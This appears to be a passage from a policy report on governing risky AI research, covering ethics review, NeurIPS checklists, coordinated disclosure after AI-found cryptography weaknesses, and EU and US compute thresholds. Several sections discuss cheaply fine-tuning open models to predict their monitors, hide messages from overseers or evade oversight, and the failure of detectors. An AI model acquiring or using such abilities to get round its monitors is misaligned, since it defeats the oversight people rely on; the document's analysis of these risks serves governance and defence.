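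None of the three recommendations mentions invented identities, so the committee either didn't know about them or didn't think they needed separate advice. If it didn't know, the case would resemble the one in Minnesota, where the board also relied on the researchers' description. A committee that approves a plan without seeing the messages participants will receive can miss the worst part of a study.

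After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, saying the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Then Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. But they had already shared a draft of their findings online, and when they closed access to it, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded. The university told 404 Media that the ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments.

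The moderators contrasted the experiment with work by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were. That method is clearly better for the forum's users because it deceives none of them. But if the Zurich team had fine-tuned its model and tested it only on old posts, an ethics committee, which mainly examines risks to participants, would have found little to object to. The model might have been just as persuasive, and anyone who obtained it could have used it on real people.

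### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review, which considers a project's risks to society instead of its risks to participants. It began in 2020 with grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. The review takes place between the decision to fund a project and the release of the money:

1. Researchers add a statement to their grant application. It describes the project's main risks to society, including risks to particular groups, and explains how the design of the research will reduce them.
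2. The grant programme chooses the projects it wants to fund on their merits.
3. A panel of academics from several fields, among them computer science, medicine, philosophy and the social sciences, reads the statements for those projects.
4. The panel either accepts a statement or sends it back with comments, and the researchers reply or change their plans.
5. The programme releases the money once the researchers have completed the review.

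Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, published its first results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. The panel had reviewed 41 proposals in a year and sent back roughly three in ten of the applications for smaller grants. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, dual use and unrepresentative data. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed researchers who had been through the process, 58% thought it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

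These results are encouraging, but they are the opinions of people who had just received grants. A researcher can believe that a review improved a project without the project becoming any safer, and Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group of similar, unreviewed projects. The grantees' willingness to go through the review again is probably the most useful finding, because it suggests that the review didn't cause much delay or resentment. Other grant programmes at Stanford later adopted the process.

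A panel like Stanford's could ask questions about a self-prediction project that an IRB can't, such as whether the training could help a model predict its monitors, whether the researchers plan to measure that, and whether they will publish the code if it does. Researchers seeking funding have a reason to answer carefully, and they can still change the experiment because they haven't run it yet.

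But the process depends on a grant, and it happens only once. A researcher could think of a $15 run months after the panel had cleared the project that pays their salary, and they would not have to return to the panel unless it had made that a condition. A university's panel would also miss work that companies pay for. Park and three colleagues all list Cognizant AI Lab, a company laboratory, as an affiliation, and only two of the four also list a university.

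### From impact statements to a checklist

AI conferences also influence company researchers, because many of them want to publish there. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist in 2019 to make results easier to reproduce, and in 2020 required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, credit the 2020 requirement with establishing that peer reviewers may consider a paper's social consequences. They say other leading AI conferences later adopted both measures.

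The conference also recruited ethics reviewers in 2020. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and the ethics reviewers looked at flagged papers that were good enough to accept on technical grounds. The organisers reported 13 such papers. They rejected four because of ethical concerns and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more fully or removing a problematic dataset.

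NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so it rejected fewer than one in 2,000 on ethical grounds. Even a careful review could produce such a low rate, because most AI papers are harmless and reviewers had already turned down many of the rest for technical reasons. But ethics specialists saw a paper only if somebody noticed a problem first, and the Minnesota paper shows how easily reviewers who are judging technical merit can overlook one. The specialists made a considerable difference to the papers they did examine, of which the conference rejected nearly a third and asked for changes in more than half.

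In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a longer checklist that covers ethics as well as reproducibility. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short reason. The version that Park and colleagues completed in 2026 has 16 questions, each with guidelines for answering.

The guidelines on broader impacts are quite reasonable. They ask authors to mention possible misuse when their work has a direct path to a harmful application, but not when a general-purpose method might speed up somebody else's harmful project. For instance, a better image generator has a direct path to disinformation, whereas a better way of training all neural networks does not. This spares thousands of authors from speculating about remote harms. The guidelines are less helpful for self-prediction, where the path to harm is indirect and the authors are best placed to judge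 how indirect it is.

### How one paper answered

Five of the answers that Park and colleagues gave bear on the risks of their experiment:

| Subject of the question | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to data and code | Yes | The code is public |
| The conference's code of ethics | Yes | The research follows standard guidelines |
| Broader impacts | Yes | The paper discusses both less misinformation and possible misuse for sophisticated deception |
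| Safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse | Not applicable | The work fine-tunes existing open models and releases no new high-risk foundation model |
| IRB approval | Not applicable | The research involves no human subjects |

Every answer on the form is acceptable. The broader impacts question covers whether the paper discusses possible harms, and it does. The safeguards question covers data or models likely to be misused, which hardly describes a small model that predicts which trivia questions it can answer. The study had no human subjects. The guidelines encourage authors to release their code but do not require it.

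Park and colleagues acknowledged in one answer that somebody might misuse the ability they had strengthened, but this didn't require them to do anything about the risk in another. The question on safeguards covers the release of data and models, and they released a method. Under the guidelines, "not applicable" means that a paper poses no high risk of misuse, and the authors decide what counts as high. The code, which matters most to somebody who wants to repeat the training, comes up only in the questions about reproducibility, where publishing it counts in a paper's favor.

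For this paper the gap did no harm, because the risk was remote and the code is useful. But another team could fine-tune the same models to hide messages from their overseers, and publish the code but not the altered weights. That team could discuss the danger in a paragraph and truthfully give the same answers to the questions on code, broader impacts and human subjects. It could also mark the question on safeguards as not applicable, since it had released no model or dataset. An attentive reviewer might still flag the paper, and an ethics reviewer might object, but these answers would not distinguish it from the trivia study.

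No one seems to check the answers closely, either. Park and colleagues answered the question about computing resources by citing eight older graphics processors or one A100, but their comparison of training times used two A100s. Under the guidelines for that question, authors should also disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more computing than the paper reports. Park and colleagues answered "yes" without addressing this. These small slips in a careful paper don't affect its results, but a reviewer would need to know how much computing a run takes and how many failures preceded it to judge how easily somebody else could repeat the work.

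Authors also complete the form too late to affect the experiment, when they submit a finished paper that they may already have posted as a preprint. Rejection would deny them a publication, but nobody would lose access to the method. The threat of rejection may still make researchers more careful next time, particularly students who need publications to find a job. It doesn't deter people who never planned to submit a paper.

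Two more questions would make the form more useful for this kind of research. The first is whether the work strengthens an ability that could help a model avoid oversight and, if so, whether the authors measured that effect. The second is how much it would cost a stranger to repeat the result using only what the authors publish. Park and colleagues could have answered that the effect was possible but unmeasured, and that a repeat would cost about $15 in computing. Those answers would not be a reason to reject their paper, but similar answers for a paper on hidden messages would be a good reason to send it to an ethics reviewer before anyone released the code.

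### A stricter rule for claims of safety

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a different change to the NeurIPS rules. They are concerned about papers that declare a powerful model safe enough to release while withholding the evidence. Under their plan, authors would list every such claim and the material somebody would need to check it. They would normally publish that material, but if publication would be dangerous, they would show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors instead. If they could do neither, they could still mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release.

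The proposal is meant for papers like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, because OpenAI kept the evidence private and chose its own outside reviewers. A panel working for the conference could have examined the private material and judged whether it supported OpenAI's conclusion that the model had not reached High capability.

The plan would cover two groups of papers. The first is papers on models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The second is papers that report any test, whatever the result, for one of four dangerous abilities: autonomous hacking, self-replication, strategic deception and helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Vishwarupe and colleagues added the second group so that nobody could avoid the rule by training a small but dangerous model.

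The trivia study would fall into neither group. Its models are too small for the first, and Park and colleagues named deception as a risk but did not test for it. Even a brief test would have brought their paper under the rule, so researchers who want to avoid the extra work would have a reason not to test for the danger they are worried about. The conference could reduce this problem by also covering papers whose authors name such a risk without testing for it, although some authors might then stop mentioning the risk.

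## Disclosure of security flaws and the 2026 cryptography findings

AI conferences can reject a paper, but they have no routine for warning the people its results put at risk. Computer security researchers have had one for decades, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells whoever can fix it, allows a fixed time for the repair, and then makes the flaw public. This works well for software because a program usually has an owner who can repair it. In 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, where a repair can take years. Dangerous fine-tuning methods are even harder to handle this way, because nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

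### Report, deadline, patch, publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web browser will run an attacker's code when it opens a certain kind of image. She would normally go through these steps:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the browser's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker has a fixed time, traditionally 90 days, to write a patch.
3. The maker sends the patch to users.
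4. She publishes the details once users have had time to install it. If the maker misses the deadline, she publishes anyway.

The deadline works because of the threat to publish in the last step. A company that can keep a flaw secret for as long as it likes has little reason to pay for a quick repair, because its customers don't know they are exposed. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the same flaw. Publication on a fixed date embarrasses a slow company and lets its customers protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. But it can also hurt those customers if the company was doing its best and needed another month.

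Between 2019 and 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported 376 flaws under a 90-day deadline. The software's makers had fixed 93% of them by early 2022. Repairs took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, and makers missed only one deadline in 2021, allowing for a short grace period. The deadlines probably helped, but Project Zero had no comparison group of flaws reported without one. Many of its reports also went to large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which have the resources to fix flaws quickly.

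From 2021, Project Zero gave users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published details of the flaw. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team dropped this rule because of AI. Attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days give users a false sense of secrecy. Several people are also more likely than before to find the same flaw independently.

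The effect of rediscovery is easy to calculate. If an attacker has a chance p of finding the flaw on any given day, the chance that it happens within n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Daily chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 60% |

A 90-day wait does little harm when rediscovery is rare, but a flaw will probably not stay secret that long when rediscovery is common. Anthropic cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The new limits apply in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the greater likelihood of rediscovery.

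A shorter deadline helps only if software makers can meet it. If a fix still takes 52 days, a 30-day deadline leaves users exposed for 22 days to an attack that anybody can read about. Makers already seem overloaded. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly update for July, and a series of outages in November suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often makers met their deadlines in 2026 that is comparable to Project Zero's earlier figures.

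OpenAI has proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, drawing on the example of PHP, a programming language used for websites. Under the plan, a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). This is sensible because maintainers usually know who depends on their code. The maker of an open-weight model, however, often doesn't know who is running it.

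### An attack on a scheme nobody used

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, the kind of mathematics a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards, asked cryptographers for new signature schemes because a powerful quantum computer could break most of those in use today. HAWK had reached the third round of NIST's selection process after two years of expert review.

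In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, and longer keys removed much of its appeal.

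Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and notified NIST's public mailing list. The designers had between four and eight weeks' warning and helped verify the result, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate on 29 July, but the designers had withdrawn it by 3 August, according to Wetmore (2026) in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

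Publishing everything was clearly right here. No product relied on HAWK, so attackers could do nothing with the paper, while designers of other schemes could learn from it. If the same attack had appeared after websites and browsers had adopted HAWK, they would all have had to change. The case supports attacking new schemes early, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do about a weakness in a system that billions of people already use.

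Checking a finding can take longer than making it. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A 30-day deadline is hard to meet if the recipient spends most of it verifying the report.

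Anthropic ended its July account by asking how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It wanted academics, companies and governments to work out an answer together.

### The December dispute

The companies and the government were already discussing a version of that question in private. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told US officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The officials worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which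 tests AI models.

On 30 November Anthropic published a paper on theoretical weaknesses in some "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The discoveries mentioned in the statement were separate from Anthropic's paper, though many readers connected the two.

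On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by the next day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

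In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended continued research and did not announce a pause or mention a request for one.

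It remains unclear what the NSA asked for. VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Reports from two news organisations with sources inside the discussions are fairly good evidence that officials asked for something. But without the wording, outsiders can't tell whether the request was to restrict one line of work for a few weeks or to stop all cryptography research.

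Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supported careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She opposed slowing the research itself, arguing that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

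The companies' experience supports Goldwasser's argument. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so other laboratories might well do the same. But both companies have some of the best models, and an adversary without such models might take much longer. Goldwasser's argument also doesn't address theft, which VandeHei reports that officials feared. China might steal the files well before it could repeat the work.

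There is also a decent argument for a narrow pause that her article doesn't answer. The known remedy for weaknesses in the old encryption is to move to the new standards. More work on turning those weaknesses into practical attacks would not change that advice much, and would create something worth stealing. Cryptographers still need research on the new standards to learn how long to make the keys before everybody depends on those standards. A pause on all cryptography research would stop this testing too. The better policy is to keep testing the new standards and tightly restrict work on practical attacks against the old ones, which is close to what the companies say they are doing.

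The secrecy also did harm. Neither the government nor the companies named the affected standards or said how badly the findings weakened them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and says the lack of detail led to dire speculation. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by the end of the week an American official was reassuring people that they "don't need to hoard food". Withholding the names may have been justified, since they would have shown attackers where to look. But the companies could have explained on 2 December, as they did on 5 December, that their unpublished findings had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper.

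The companies set no date for publishing their methods, and a 90-day deadline would make little sense when replacing encryption takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, don't expect to finish replacing encryption in their own systems until the first half of 2027. But without a deadline, outsiders have no way to press the companies or the government if the secrecy lasts too long.

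### Who can use the warning

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, had anticipated much of this difficulty. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they asked when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps those who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. It also depends on whether a good defence is possible, whether publication makes anyone more likely to build it, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

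Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can write one patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from the debate over disclosing software flaws without checking whether the same conditions held. They wanted the field to consider the practices of several neighbouring fields and then write rules to suit its own problems, but they didn't argue that AI research should be secret.

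The events of 2026 fit their argument well:

| Finding | Who can act on it | What they can do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a browser | The maker | Send users a patch | Users who don't install it |
| The attack on HAWK | The designers and NIST | Drop the scheme | Nothing, because nobody used it |
| A weakness in encryption already in use | Everyone who runs it | Move to a newer standard | Older systems, and messages that somebody has already recorded |
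| A cheap way to train an open model to evade oversight | Builders of detectors, evaluators and makers of later models | Test for the ability and watch for it | Every copy of the model already downloaded |

Whether publication makes the public safer depends heavily on the quality of the defence it prompts. Suppose ten groups already know how to train a model to hide messages from its overseers, and no detector catches them. If publication raises the number to 100 but leads somebody to build a detector that catches 95% of the altered models, five escape instead of ten and the public is safer. If the detector catches half, 50 escape. With b groups before publication and a afterwards, the detector has to catch more than 1 − b/a of the models to reduce the number that escape, which is 90% in this example. If publication adds only two groups to the original ten, the threshold is about 17%.

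Nobody knows these numbers for a real method, and the calculation treats every escape as equally harmful. It still suggests that detectors as weak as those Donnelly and colleagues tried would not make up for a large increase in the number of people able to train a dangerous ability.

### Applying it to a fine-tuning result

Coordinated disclosure can still be useful for open-weight models, even though nobody can patch them. When a person trains a model to deceive overseers and runs it at home, there is no overseer for it to deceive. The danger comes when the model reaches somebody else, such as a company that downloads it to handle customer complaints, or when a developer's ordinary training produces the same ability by accident. The company and the developer can protect themselves if they have a working test for that ability.

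Evaluators and people who build detectors should therefore learn of the findings first. They need to know that the training works and to have examples of the altered model's output or, better, controlled access to the model. They can often do without the training recipe, which is the part an attacker wants most. In software, it is much harder to separate what defenders need from what attackers want, because a developer generally needs the details of a flaw to fix it.

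The makers of open models should also be told, though they can do less. They could add the new test to their checks before the next release, or change their training if the ability appears by itself. They can't yet stop others from training the ability into the next model.

A deadline would still be useful for a fine-tuning result, mainly to limit how long a researcher can keep colleagues waiting. It would not put pressure on one company, as a software deadline does, because no company is responsible for detecting every altered model. Thirty days would be enough to try existing detectors on a small model, since a training run like that of Park and colleagues takes only hours. If a detector works reliably, the researcher can publish everything together with the detector.

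The software rule works badly if every detector fails, because publishing the recipe would then give attackers a method without giving anyone a defence. The researcher should publish the detectors' failure, which developers urgently need to know about, and withhold the recipe until an agreed review date. This resembles staged release, except that the delay is tied to a specific task. The delay may be short anyway, because several groups published work on training self-prediction within months of one another in 2026, and a more dangerous method could be rediscovered just as quickly.

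### A channel for reporting dangerous abilities

A researcher who wants to warn the right people has to know who they are. A proposal from June 2024 tried to solve this by adapting coordinated disclosure to "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities of AI systems that could seriously threaten public safety or security but might also help defenders. It had three roles:

1. Finders, such as AI companies and independent researchers, would report evidence of a dangerous ability. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
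2. A coordinator inside the US government would receive the reports and pass on the important ones.
3. Defenders, mainly government agencies in working groups for particular risks, would assess each report and prepare a response before the public heard about it.

For example, a company might discover before release that its model could break into the control systems of power stations. The coordinator would alert the agencies responsible, and they could use the same model to find and fix the weak points. In another example, an improvement to an openly available biology tool makes it better at designing pathogens. The report would then mainly give agencies time to follow developments and build countermeasures.

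The proposal took its definition of dangerous abilities from a 2023 executive order, which included evading human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Training a model to hide messages would fit that description, but self-knowledge about trivia would not. Many of the experts consulted for the proposal thought such definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies that fear punishment to report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while companies that doubt their legal protection may report too little. The large number of software flaws in 2026 suggests that the first problem is a serious risk.

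The proposal also gave priority to the most advanced models, because their makers would probably find the most powerful new abilities first. The number of finders was expected to grow over time, and the proposal recommended that AI companies set up a way for independent researchers to report to them. A $15 experiment on a small open model would still have had very low priority.

As of December 2026, nothing quite like this exists publicly. Congress has not created the coordinator, and President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. But the cryptography findings followed much the same process. Companies found a dangerous ability and told two government bodies, the NSA prepared guidance, and operators of sensitive networks received a warning before anyone published a method. Early reporting succeeded, even though the public part of the process went badly.

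The current arrangement depends on private relationships between the government and a few large companies. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden examination of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He considers the handling of the cryptography findings smart and proactive. He may be right, but outsiders can't see which reports officials ignored, how long they took to answer the others, or what they asked the companies to stop doing.

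A student who gets a worrying result from an open model could write to the model's maker or a government institute, but she has no standard form for the report, no deadline for a reply and no assurance that it will reach anyone who builds detectors. The NSA has the expertise to judge a weakness in encryption, but it is much less clear who in government should judge whether a small fine-tuned model has learned to recognise when it is being tested.

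## AI laws, hosting sites and small training runs

The main AI laws don't require a student who fine-tunes a small open model for a few hours to report anything. They apply to developers who use enormous amounts of computing power, and this kind of training uses very little. The student does depend on companies that publish open models, host them for download or rent out processors, and those companies can set conditions. But they lose most of their influence once somebody has a copy of the model.

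### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who alters another company's model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the kind of large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's rough test is whether the alteration took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

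Developers don't always publish that figure. A modifier who can't find or estimate it instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

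The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026. These can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover models used only for research before they are placed on the market. Uploading a model to a public site for download can count as placing it on the market, but only in the course of a commercial activity.

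Passing the test would bring little safety review. A modifier's duties cover only the modification. If the model carries no systemic risk and has a free and open-source licence, the modifier doesn't have to write technical documentation, and mainly needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the new training data. Neither would show whether the model had become better at evading its monitors. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them for dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as carrying systemic risk, but it would be unlikely to designate a very small one.

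### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws that share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
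| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Allowance for research | No exemption for universities | Accredited colleges and universities in the state, for academic research on AI | Sharing a model mainly for research is not "deployment" |

The dates for California and Illinois come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The research allowance for Illinois comes from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the final law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds.

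Every frontier developer has to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Large developers also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an independent auditor every year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies its fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones only to large developers.

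The lawmakers had in mind some of the same abilities that worry people about fine-tuning. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. This exception is sensible because a company that looked for deception would otherwise have more incidents to report than one that didn't.

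All three laws add the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. If a company released an open model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, a student who fine-tuned it for an hour would have a model whose total exceeded that figure. The student would not be a frontier developer in New York, because the law requires that the person has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The engrossed Illinois bill is less clear, because it defines the developer by the model's total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York.

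### One run against the thresholds

The self-knowledge training by Park and colleagues shows how far a small run falls below these limits. The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating the number of operations from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L the running time in seconds, H the most operations each processor can do per second, and U the share of that speed it reaches in practice. The run used two A100s for 13,659 seconds. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the usual number format for training. If both processors ran at full speed throughout, the total would be 2 × 13,659 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Real runs are less efficient. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a slightly lower top speed for A100s and 50% use, which would bring the total to about 4.1 × 10¹⁸.

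The usual estimate of the compute used in a language model's original training is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to produce a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 1.54 billion parameters, and its developer, Alibaba, reported training the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. This gives about 1.66 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 5.5 × 10²². The Commission works through the same two figures for an unnamed model.

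| | Operations | Multiple of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' run, at most | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| A third of 10²³, the EU's fixed figure | 3.3 × 10²² | 3,900 |
| A third of Qwen2.5 1.5B's original training | 5.5 × 10²² | 6,500 |
| The three state laws' threshold | 10²⁶ | 12 million |

These gaps are so wide that errors in the inputs hardly matter. If Alibaba had used only half as many tokens for its smaller models, the run would still fall short of the one-third test by a factor of more than 3,000. A run using the slowest method that Park and colleagues tried, which took 4.28 times as long, would still fall short by a factor of about 1,500. Even with the original training included, the total would have to be about 600 times larger for the state laws to apply.

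Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the one-third test amounts to whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the threshold would be 6 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens, or 1/20,000 of that threshold, when they tried to restore missing biology knowledge to their filtered models.

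### The case for a high threshold

These laws exclude small training runs by design. The Commission wanted a simple test because many people have to work out whether the rules apply to them. Developers can estimate computing power before training begins, when a model's abilities can't yet be measured, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. It set the threshold as a share of the computing power used in the original training, not as a fixed number, to treat small and large models alike, since the same alteration takes more computing power on a larger model.

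A high threshold also spares many people pointless work. In July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text. If each had needed one day of paperwork, the total would have been about 900 working years, mostly spent on models that pose no unusual risk. However, *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

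Computing power is limited as a test because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses a third of the original computing power to make a significant difference, but a far smaller one can too. Park and colleagues raised their model's d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 with about one part in 20,000 of its original training.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a limit low enough to catch an eight-hour job on one processor would also catch people teaching a model to translate recipes or answer questions about parking permits. A run that rewarded a model for misleading its monitors might use the same amount of computing power as one that rewarded it for admitting ignorance. The lawmakers' choice of a threshold is a good one for large models, but any rule for small runs would therefore have to depend on the ability the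 researcher wants to train.

### What a licence can forbid

The law doesn't regulate small training runs, so any conditions have to come from the companies that researchers rely on. The first is the model's developer, which can set conditions in the licence. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 1.5B under the Apache licence, which lets anyone alter and share the model for any purpose. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, another family that Park and colleagues fine-tuned, bans certain uses, including military ones.

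Such bans are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a European think tank, cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible and persuade a court to act, which might work against a company that sells a product built on the model but is nearly useless against somebody who trains a copy at home.

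The EU's rules also discourage this kind of restriction. To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a licence must not limit what people do with the model, beyond requirements such as crediting the original developer and sharing altered versions on the same terms. A developer that bans military use therefore loses the exemptions. The Commission allows reasonable security measures such as verifying users' identities, so a developer can control who downloads the model directly from the developer without losing the exemptions.

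### Taking a model off a hosting site

Hosting sites can usually act faster than licensors. On Hugging Face, a developer can gate a model, so people must give contact details or wait for approval before downloading it. The site can also remove a model. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, an open model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

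Hosting sites act under their own policies because the laws on frontier models give them almost no responsibility. In the EU, when a developer uploads a model to another company's site, the developer rather than the site counts as the provider. The European Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but a recall is no better than a takedown at removing private copies.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that takedowns fail because users who have downloaded a model can pass it on by other means. Some developers avoid hosting sites from the start. The French company Mistral, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another, so no single company can stop the copying.

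NTIA also points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect. Takedowns are therefore least effective against the small models discussed here. Qwen2.5 1.5B takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a cheap memory stick and runs on an ordinary laptop. A LoRA add-on is much smaller.

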